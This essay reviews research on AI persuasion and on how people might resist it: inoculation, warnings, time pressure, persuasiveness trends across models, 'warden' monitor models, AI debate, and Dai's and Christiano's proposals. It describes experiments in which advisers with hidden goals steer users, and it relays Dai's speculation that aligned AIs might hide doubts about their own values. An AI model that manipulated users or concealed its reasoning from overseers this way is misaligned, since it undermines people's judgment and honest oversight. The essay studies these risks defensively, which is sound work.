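The evidence for inoculation is fairly good, though most of it comes from fixed messages such as headlines and posts. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked across many subjects and gave some protection against arguments the training had not covered. *AI Watchdog* cites a more recent meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped them tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything.

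It also cites five less encouraging studies, with 7,286 people. Training against emotional manipulation taught people to recognise it, but they became no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Recognising a technique and judging a claim are separate skills, so the YouTube result doesn't show that viewers would have believed fewer falsehoods. The distinction matters even more for AI persuasion, because when Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics on questions of public policy, it changed about as many minds as when they did not.

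Komissarov wants to apply inoculation to AI directly. In his courses, students practise deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, check it or ask an expert, and they see its failures first-hand. He argues that telling people about these failures is only a supportive defence, and that someone who has been fooled by an AI learns more than someone who has heard that it happens. His evidence is what he noticed in his own classes, and he says the idea still needs testing. Orchinik and Rand's result counts somewhat against him, since a paragraph of plain information halved the chatbot's effect. But they measured opinions straight after the conversation, and the protection from first-hand experience might still last longer.

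A chatbot could also give the lessons. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* presents one that trains people through discussion, and compares it with reading and writing exercises in an experiment with 65 people, on topics including binge drinking and dental hygiene. The paper describes the method as viable. A chatbot would make practice cheap to provide, but it would also let the company that runs it influence which arguments people learn to resist.

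The protection seems to need renewing. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a research summary for animal advocates, recommends a memory exercise about ten days after the first lesson. It also reports that short videos work as well as long ones. If forgetting is the main problem, people would need occasional reminders for as long as they used an AI adviser. Such reminders are practical for a general lesson about manipulation, but less so for specific replies to every moral argument people might hear.

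### Better judgement or more distrust?

A good test of training has to measure whether people still accept good information, as well as whether they become harder to persuade. Training could make people very hard to manipulate just by teaching them to believe nothing.

For factual claims, researchers can measure whether training improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7. They measured discernment by subtracting the average rating of the false claims from that of the true ones. Suppose someone rates true claims at 5 and false ones at 3.5. If training lowers both ratings by a point, she has become more suspicious, but her discernment hasn't improved, because the gap is still 1.5.

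The researchers identified common persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and taught them to some of their 749 American participants. The lesson also reminded people that a persuasively presented claim isn't necessarily false. The gap was 0.23 points larger on average for trained people than for those who received no lesson, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar claims, it was 0.42 points larger, which probably wasn't due to chance. Belief in true claims was the same in every group, so the lesson had not made people cynical.

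The reminder mattered in a parallel test on language models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of strategies without the reminder, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 because it began to doubt true claims. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. People who learned the strategies alone showed no such harm, but the result illustrates how training to spot persuasion can lead to doubting anything persuasive.

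The parallel test also shows that trying out training on simulated people can mislead. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer as if it were various American adults. The same briefing widened the model's gap by 1.29 points, whereas real people improved by less than a fifth of that amount. Fan and colleagues found another mismatch, this time on the request for money. In OpenAI's own tests, AI models playing the target gave in up to 57% of the time, compared with 32.4% of untrained humans.

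The evidence on good influence in conversations with AI is scattered across several experiments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested a chatbot that gave people evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot reduced belief about as much in people who learned beforehand that it would try to change their minds as in people who thought it was neutral. Its effect fell substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments.

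DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, found that warning people about party bias made ChatGPT less persuasive when it argued against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They had told it to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning.

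| Method | Contested or unwelcome influence | Influence that was probably good |
|---|---|---|
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Reduced by about half | Not tested |
| Notice that the AI will try to persuade (Costello and colleagues) | Not tested | Not clearly reduced |
| Warning of party bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Not tested | Reduced by 28% |
| Role-play tutorial (Fan and colleagues) | Fewer people paid the AI that had no cause | Fewer people donated to charity |
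| Lesson on persuasion strategies (Guo and colleagues) | Some improvement on unfamiliar claims | Belief in true claims unchanged |

Warnings may make people examine arguments more closely, so that one-sided political arguments lose some of their force while strong evidence keeps it. That is an optimistic reading of the first two rows, which involved different warnings. Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had a goal, and Orchinik and Rand also told them that it might be selective or manipulative. The economic experiment suggests that a warning can protect mistaken opinions as well as sound ones, at least when it appeals to party loyalty. Someone could use such a warning to keep people away from an honest adviser.

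Orchinik and Rand point out that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. That is reassuring about people's general attitude, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss every argument from the chatbot she is using, including the good ones. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers should test the warning on persuasion that benefits people.

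Fan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Their tutorial made people harder to persuade, both for the charity and for the AI whose only goal was to get money, which they call general resistance. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants gave the charity more on average than untrained ones ($72 compared with $63) and the other AI less ($43 compared with $61). But so few people paid the second AI that one or two large payments could have changed its average. The tutorial may also have changed which people agreed to pay. Trained participants rated the hotel adviser as more truthful and more socially responsible, though it was quietly promoting particular hotels. That could mean they were not wary enough of it.

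Whether training protects people's values is harder to test, because researchers cannot mark a moral conclusion true or false as Guo and colleagues marked claims. They could write two arguments for the same conclusion, one sound and one deliberately flawed, and give each to different people. Good training would make people resist the flawed argument more than the sound one. The researchers would need to agree only on what counts as a flaw in reasoning, which is easier than agreeing on whether the teacher should leave her money to the hospital.

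### Over weeks, and against a persuader that adapts

None of these experiments measured whether warnings or training protect a person's moral standards. Some of the political topics were partly moral, including the death penalty and marriage for gay couples. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the warning's effect varied by topic, but their second study had about 80 people on each of its 15 questions, enough to detect only very large differences. A simple next step would be to add a warning to Lyu and colleagues' experiment with moral dilemmas.

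The conversations were also short. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had between two and six, while the teacher talked to her adviser for weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that a notice becomes less effective as people get used to it. In a long relationship, people would also weigh the notice against their own experience. If the adviser had filled in the teacher's tax return correctly and found her a good plumber, she might have thought that a general statement that such systems can mislead people didn't apply to hers.

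The persuaders in these experiments did not adapt to the protection. To keep the comparison fair, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell the chatbot which notice each person had seen, but a real campaign would know what notices the law required and could plan for them. A chatbot told that its user had read a warning might praise her caution, admit to a bias on some minor point, and invite her to check a few facts it had chosen because they were true. It might also stop arguing and offer to help her write down her own thoughts. The only warnings researchers have tried with that kind of writing help made no difference.

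## Is there time to build the competence?

Shah doubted that people could defend their values, because they would need great competence and would have to acquire it quickly. Time might run out during a conversation, if arguments arrive faster than a person can examine them. It might also run out over the years, if AI systems improve at persuading faster than people improve at resisting. The retired teacher had days to think between her conversations. But if her adviser became more persuasive with every update, a lesson she took this year might not protect her next year.

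### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026 and was later revised, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. To find strong human persuaders, they held a four-round tournament to pick the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people, and recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about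 eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
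| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other leads are based on all three combined. Within a single experiment, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments, and the best of them was still 4 points below the average AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

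Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to throughput, the rate at which a persuader delivers text or claims. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

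Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 73 seconds to read a 294-word reply, before checking anything in it. Reading six such replies takes more than seven minutes, about half of a typical conversation, which lasted 14 minutes. If she spent the rest of the time checking claims and none of it typing, she would have less than 11 seconds for each of the 37 claims. With the slowed AI, she would have nearly eight minutes during the five waits between six replies to think about 12 claims, or almost 40 seconds each.

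Most people do not seem to have checked the persuader's claims much. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The slowed AI both said less and left people more time to think, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers favour the first explanation, because the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But they acknowledge that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to argue back. Testing an AI that wrote 294 words and waited 90 seconds before sending them would help to settle this. Extra thinking time could help a great deal if people are moved because they have had no chance to object,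 but it may not help much if they are moved because one claim out of 37 happens to appeal to them.

Chatbots probably persuade by more than the volume of facts they present. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in conversations about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. Telling the chatbots to rely on facts and evidence seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change people's opinions more, while those that urged people to take action did. These last comparisons are only correlations, but they suggest that someone who had learned to cope with a flood of facts could still face a chatbot that persuades in another way.

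Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had some control over the pace. A conversation ended automatically only after four minutes of inactivity, so they could have taken two or three minutes over each reply, or asked about just the claim that mattered most. An AI can write faster than anyone can read, but that doesn't by itself force people to answer quickly.

### What haste does to judgement

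Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge 32 news headlines, half of them true. People with no time limit were right 72.7% of the time, and those with a six-second limit were right 69.6%. The limit made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to call a headline true. The loss was small, but the limit was also mild, since people in a pilot study without one typically took 6.9 seconds.

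Sultan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bago and others in which people had seven seconds to judge each headline while doing a second mental task, and could then revise their answer without either burden. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines. This is encouraging for anyone who can return to a question later, though the experiment does not separate the effect of haste from that of the second task.

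A more recent experiment suggests that coming back later may not be enough if the first reading was rushed. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), 110 people received news items on their phones three times a day for two weeks. An AI had rewritten some of the items to include falsehoods. People sometimes had only seven seconds to read an item, but they always had unlimited time to judge it. The reading limit made false items seem more accurate and had no clear effect on true ones, which shrank the gap between people's ratings of true and false news by about a quarter.

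Headlines are much shorter than an adviser's replies, and nobody in these experiments was arguing with the reader. Still, if the damage happens during reading, the teacher's free days between conversations protected her less than they seem to have. Thinking about what she remembered would not have revealed a flaw she had missed while reading. She would have had to reread the conversation, which is easy when it is in writing, though few people do it.

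Temperament protects some people better than others. According to *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory*, people who enjoy effortful thinking are less likely to be swayed by the number of arguments regardless of their quality. If AI is persuasive partly because readers take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, people with this trait should be less vulnerable to it. But the trait is a lasting difference between people, and a short course is unlikely to produce it.

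### Are AI systems becoming more persuasive?

Direct measurements of persuasion suggest that AI systems are becoming more persuasive, but slowly and unevenly. We can't judge how much time there is from progress in programming or mathematics, because a system could improve greatly at both without becoming a better persuader.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, and by slightly more among models that the researchers had all taught to converse in the same way. But among models that companies had given their final training by their own methods, the estimated increase was 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.2 to 1.9.

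These finishing methods, called post-training, seem to matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the researchers estimated that both used the same computing power in initial training. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the same gain from size alone would have taken about 160 times as much. The newer version also made more false claims. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both larger, were less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o, so a newer or larger model is not reliably more persuasive.

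Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a model that predicted which of several replies would change a person's mind most. Using this predictor raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign or a fraudster could therefore use a strongly persuasive model without access to the largest systems, and restraint by a few leading companies would not prevent this.

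Chen and colleagues tested one set of models in August 2025 and their successors in November. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it is a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 with the newer version. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 points to 2.9, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. Each gain is uncertain by several points, and the experiments differed in design. The August chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage, while the November ones argued for or against it depending on the person. Still, all three successors gained on Grok 4, which is weak evidence of improvement.

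An earlier experiment in a similar setting found no clear difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and human campaign advertising, but in August 2025 the newer models were more persuasive than the advertising. On immigration, they raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. Their data fit that view, but the length of the conversations may also have helped the chatbots, since the video lasted a minute at most.

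The 2026 experiments show no clear trend. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, that Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. An older Claude model ranked above the newer GPT-5.4, which suggests that the company's methods mattered at least as much as the model's date. The six models together moved people about 13 points, while the March 2025 GPT-4o had moved people 11.8 points in the earlier British study. The comparison is loose because the British study covered different issues and used a mixture of instructions, some of them less effective, but it doesn't suggest a sudden leap.

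### Is there a ceiling?

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training they had tried would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. These figures reflect the limits of early 2025 methods rather than a limit on how far people can be moved. The researchers mention theories of communication that propose hard psychological limits on persuasion, but their experiments did not find where such a limit lies.

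Average changes in opinion can also make the limit of persuasion seem closer than it is, because someone who already rates a policy at 85 out of 100 can move only 15 points towards it. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI for a quarter of an hour, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who had talked to different groups of humans. About half of the AI's opponents still didn't support the proposal, so AI could still become more persuasive.

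Attention may be a tighter limit. Participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. By then, the humans' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

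Both limits would protect the teacher less than they protect a voter who talks to a campaign chatbot once. She chose to return to her adviser because it was useful, and each conversation could renew any effect that had faded since the last. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### How quickly can people learn?

The debaters had better coaching than most people could hope for. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions the researchers had given it. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any point in it. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 0.5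 to a rise of 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

Eight hours of training may still help people resist persuasion. The debaters were learning to persuade, and their typing speed limited how much they could say. The teacher does not have to produce 294 words in a second. To resist, she may only have to notice that she has not checked the argument and decline to act on it. The coached debaters had seen exactly how the AI worked, so they might have been excellent subjects for a test of resistance, but the researchers did not try to persuade them. Trying that next would be fairly inexpensive.

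The result does bear on a different defence, in which the teacher asks a friend to argue the other side in the same chat. The friend would be at a disadvantage against the adviser, and a day of preparation might not remove it. But the experiments used only strangers, and a friend she already trusts may be more persuasive.

People can learn some things about an AI persuader in a few minutes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, while a partner tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for a human partner. But they became more discerning as the quiz went on. Their willingness to follow Claude to wrong answers fell by about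 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow it to right ones did not clearly fall. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek v3.

Part of the reason may be that some people had caught the AI arguing for a wrong answer. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results should be confirmed in another experiment. The learning also depended on people already knowing some of the answers. An AI adviser could be right about everything the teacher could check and mislead her only about what she owed to future generations, because she had no answer of her own to compare with the adviser's.

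### Reaching everybody

A protection that works in an experiment still has to reach the public. A company could show a warning to all its users with one software update, and the earlier experiments suggest that a short warning would work immediately. A fifteen-minute tutorial is almost as easy to distribute, but people have to choose to take it. Video advertisements reach people who haven't sought them out. The YouTube campaign that taught people about misleading techniques cost five cents a view. At that price, a country could show one video to 50 million adults for $2.5 million, but it would have to pay again whenever they forgot what they had learned.

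Schools would be far slower. Even if a country had a curriculum and trained teachers ready, and every eleven-year-old began lessons next year, the first of them would not turn eighteen until seven years later. People of the retired teacher's age would have learned nothing from the programme. Meanwhile, companies replace their models every few months. Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment within three months of the first because newer models had already appeared.

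Rapid model releases matter only if each new model makes old lessons less useful. A rough calculation shows how long a simple defence might last. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half. If warnings kept doing so, models would have to become twice as persuasive to move a warned person as far as they now move an unwarned one. In the 2026 British experiments, that would mean increasing the effect from about 13 points to 26. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, this would take more than a hundred million times as much computing power. But at the rate of improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o, it would take a little over two years.

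The faster estimate assumes that an unusually large jump would keep repeating, and the slower one ignores post-training. The estimates differ so widely because the pace depends much more on whether someone tries to make models persuasive than on how large the models are. On either estimate, a warning could reach people in time to do some good, but a new school curriculum might arrive too late.

### Was Shah right?

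The case for Shah's view is that the attacker can practise on everyone, while each target starts with almost no experience. A company can train a model on tens of thousands of conversations and deploy the result in every copy the same day. The teacher can learn only from her own experience, and she rarely finds out whether she judged a moral argument well. AI is already more persuasive than trained humans in text, and its audiences have trouble telling its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. If her defence requires good judgement about difficult moral arguments, she also needs the underlying philosophy, which Dai estimates will take several decades, far longer than the seven years a school programme would need. Even a single failure may do lasting harm if she acts on it and cannot undo the result.

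However, resisting may require much less skill than persuading. Instead of refuting all 37 claims, the teacher can ask for them one at a time, reread them the next day, and refuse to decide until someone else has looked at them. She can do this without keeping up with advances in AI, because even a model that writes ten times as fast cannot make her sign her will tonight. The persuaders have also improved gradually so far, and people in Liu and colleagues' quiz began to discount bad advice within ten questions.

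Much depends on whether a skill learned against one model carries over to stronger ones. Some results are hopeful. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked against both GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5, and people learned to discount both Claude and DeepSeek. But the topics or questions changed along with the models, and neither experiment trained people on one system and then tested them on another. A habit of slowing down seems likely to carry over, since it does not depend on what the persuader says. Skill at spotting particular tricks seems less likely to carry over, because a later model may use different ones. Researchers could test this by training people against an older model and comparing them with an untrained group against a newer model a year later.

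Shah's claim therefore seems too strong for the simpler parts of the competence and about right for the hardest part. People can learn fairly quickly to pause, check the source and ask somebody else, but there is no comparable evidence that they can quickly learn to judge unfamiliar moral arguments. The simpler habits could still partly compensate by giving people more time to decide.

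## What can protect people who cannot protect themselves?

The retired teacher may never become good enough at moral philosophy to judge her AI adviser's arguments, but other safeguards could protect her. A second AI could check what the adviser tells her. She could think where no persuader can reach her, or rules could force the adviser to slow down. The company that made the adviser could also have a duty to stop it from manipulating anyone.

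### A second AI that watches the first

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard of this kind on 120 people. Each person made four decisions with help from an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their home folder. The adviser was honest in two of the four conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them a private note after each of the adviser's messages. The warden could not block or change anything.

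People made the choice the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but by only 19 points for hiring, where the drop could have been chance. Some people would probably have made the bad choice without any prompting, so the warden may have prevented a larger share of the choices the adviser caused than the overall drop indicates.

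The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where language models also played the users, dishonest advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. The weaker warden therefore helped almost as much as the stronger one. This is encouraging because Dai expected defenders to be at a disadvantage, but these advisers had not practised against wardens, unlike the attackers he had in mind.

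The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers. With an honest adviser, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. So in a hundred conversations with dishonest advisers, a warden prevents 35 bad decisions, and in a hundred with honest ones it spoils about nine good ones. If *p* is the share of advisers that are dishonest, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the benefit and the cost are equal when:

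35*p* = 8.6(1 − *p*), so *p* = 8.6 ÷ 43.6 ≈ 0.20

By this estimate, a warden does more good than harm only if at least one adviser in five is dishonest. But being fooled and being too careful are seldom equally serious mistakes. In the coding task, worried users usually offered the assistant a few specific files instead of the whole folder, which did them little harm. A warden makes the most sense where being fooled is much worse, as with signing a will.

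The false alarms are more troubling when the subject is values. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated the honest adviser's interest in the best average return as possible manipulation. In doing so, it took a side on how much risk to accept, which is partly a question of values. Moral advice largely involves weighing competing considerations, so a warden like this one might object to most of it. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could also be more suspicious of some value systems than of others.

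Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although most had little experience with such systems. Anyone who gained control of the warden could exploit that trust, and the experiment did not test a dishonest warden. It also did not show why the warden worked. Its presence alone may have made people careful, though the simulations suggest that its specific advice mattered. A comparison group that read only a general warning would have helped, since Orchinik and Rand's warning paragraph cut a chatbot's influence by about half, roughly as much as the warden did.

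### Two advisers who disagree

The teacher could instead listen to a second AI that argues for the hospital. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 68 people, half of whom doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

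People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After talking to a single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly less than before. Debate was especially good at protecting people who had started with the right answer. Among participants with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. For the sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

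Part of debate's advantage comes from how bad the single-adviser alternative was. Combined, the figures that Rahman and colleagues report show that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a single adviser argue for the truth, and about 37% of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. People were right 70% of the time after a debate, so debate is better than a single adviser only if that adviser is wrong more than about three times in ten. Debate helps protect people from a bad adviser, but it also exposes them to a skilled case for the wrong answer even when their adviser would have given them the right one.

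We can't do a similar calculation for the teacher's question, because nobody has a verified answer to check against. The debaters in the experiment argued about claims that scientific papers could confirm or refute, so each side could expose the other's false statements. Two equally skilled systems could argue about future generations without either making a mistake that the other could demonstrate. But an opponent could at least have kept the hospital in the conversation.

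Language models that Rahman and colleagues gave human-like profiles judged the debates with 78.5% accuracy, better than the human judges. This is a reason to let an AI judge as well as argue when the question is one of fact, but letting it judge what the teacher values would leave her with no part in her own decision.

### A guard that can do philosophy

An honest adviser could believe a wrong moral argument and pass it on to the teacher. A warden that looks for hidden goals would find none. Dai has proposed a more ambitious safeguard called "metaphilosophical paternalism". AI systems would use a true theory of what makes philosophical reasoning correct to support people's reasoning and fix its errors. They would protect people from their own mistakes as well as from manipulation by others.

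He wants so much from a guard because simpler ones fail. Blocking every argument that might change someone's values would block the good ones too, and checking arguments against a list of tricks would miss a wrong argument that used none of them. The guard has to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and philosophers have long tried to do that without agreeing on how.

This is circular, because people need the guard when they cannot reliably judge philosophical arguments, but they would need the same ability to check the theory behind its judgments. If the theory were slightly wrong, the guard might block the arguments that would expose the error. A guard that decides which arguments people hear is also well placed to steer them.

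Shah hoped that a helpful AI would assist with this work, and he saw no strong reason to expect AI to be worse at philosophy, relative to its other abilities, than people are. Dai replied that engineers can safely automate a lot of research because experiments reveal its mistakes, but philosophy has no such test. He asked how anyone would know that an AI that seemed to be helping wasn't leading them astray. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview by the research organisation Forethought, Dai was still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

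Dai's 2025 post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argued that the training that makes an AI safe might also make it worse at guarding people against manipulation. An AI trained to be sure it should serve human values may learn to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on this. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, or it might have doubts and hide them. Dai presents this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed. If he is right, the AI would have learned not to follow some arguments to their conclusions, which is a serious fault because a guard against manipulation has to judge arguments.

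Even a correct theory might not be widely accepted. Another participant in the debate told Dai that many people would judge any theory by whether it condemned beliefs they already held, and that only tactics that could have persuaded them of almost anything would change their minds. A third doubted that a good theory exists. Dai thought both outcomes were possible. He hoped that long research would produce a theory about as uncontroversial as today's standards of mathematical reasoning, so that no government would have to impose it. If the theory remained controversial, he suggested, it might itself help to settle whether imposing it or using those tactics was justified. People would then be relying on the guard's own theory to decide whether the guard may manipulate them.

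Guards could also do damage if everybody had a good one. Dai imagines changing his mind in a direction his AI had not expected, and wanting to tell Christiano. His AI warns him that Christiano's AI will take the change as a sign that somebody has manipulated Dai, and may block his future messages, so he might well keep the thought to himself. If enough people did the same, moral progress would depend more on what the guards expected and let through than on what people were thinking.

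A more modest guard would avoid much of this. It could tell the teacher that she had heard only one side, that the fund had paid for her adviser, or that her reasons had changed since the first conversation. It would not need a theory of philosophy for this, because it would not judge what she owes to future generations. But it would miss a wrong argument that sounded fair, which is one of the main dangers Dai wanted a guard to catch.

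### Thinking away from the contest

Christiano relies less on judging arguments and more on giving people good conditions for thinking. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, campaign for office and fight wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to hand power to whichever AI is available first. He wants to stop competition from determining what people end up valuing.

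In his proposal, Alice and Bob each have an aligned AI that competes on their behalf and keeps them safe while they think and talk at their own pace. When they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered. In an extreme version, a person reflects in isolation and takes control of her resources only once she is ready.

As a milder measure, the teacher could put her savings in a trust for a year and talk the question over with friends, without the adviser. Courts do something similar when they sequester a jury. The jurors hear both sides, then deliberate with one another, away from newspapers and anyone who might want to influence them.

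Christiano admits that persuasion is a gap in the plan and that he has no clean answer to it. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other does not and because contact with other people helps keep them sane. But talking also lets Alice influence Bob by choosing what to leave out or by playing on his fears. They could agree early on not to manipulate each other, or they could deliberate separately for a long time. After separating, though, either might come back planning to take advantage of the other, and it would be hard to tell.

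Dai objects that cutting off outside contact also stops moral growth, and that objection applies here. A year away from every outside influence would protect the teacher from her adviser, but it would also keep her from meeting a patient whose life the hospital had saved, or a scientist working to prevent the next pandemic. Either might teach her something she could not learn by thinking on her own.

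He also doubted that people would think well if nobody put pressure on them. As he tells it, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without that pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, with people holding opinions to show which group they belong to. He thought standards of public argument were already getting worse.

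Christiano partly shared this worry. A community with badly mistaken beliefs normally loses out to its rivals, and he found it a little frightening to imagine a world where everyone else could only wait for it to correct them. But he saw little evidence that societies slide backwards permanently. He also thought people could keep some gentler competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. History is a poor guide here, because no society has been able to deliberate in the security he describes.

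The plan also raises the problem of the guard again, because somebody has to decide which news and visitors reach Alice and Bob while they think. In Christiano's proposal, their AIs would make most of those decisions.

### Slowing things down

A rule could instead make persuaders slower. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the length and speed of human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. Limiting how much an adviser may write at once might therefore help, but it may not be enough. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive, the replies were about half as long and still reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a second experiment, a single message from GPT-5.2, written for the individual reader, worked as well as a conversation.

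The results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues set a much tighter limit, cutting the AI's messages by about four-fifths and slowing it down. Costello and colleagues had also planned their samples to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Their chatbot had good evidence on its side, which may take few words to present, while a persuader with a weak case may depend more on volume. If so, a length limit would hinder bad influence more than good influence. Researchers could test this by having an AI defend true and false claims under the same limit.

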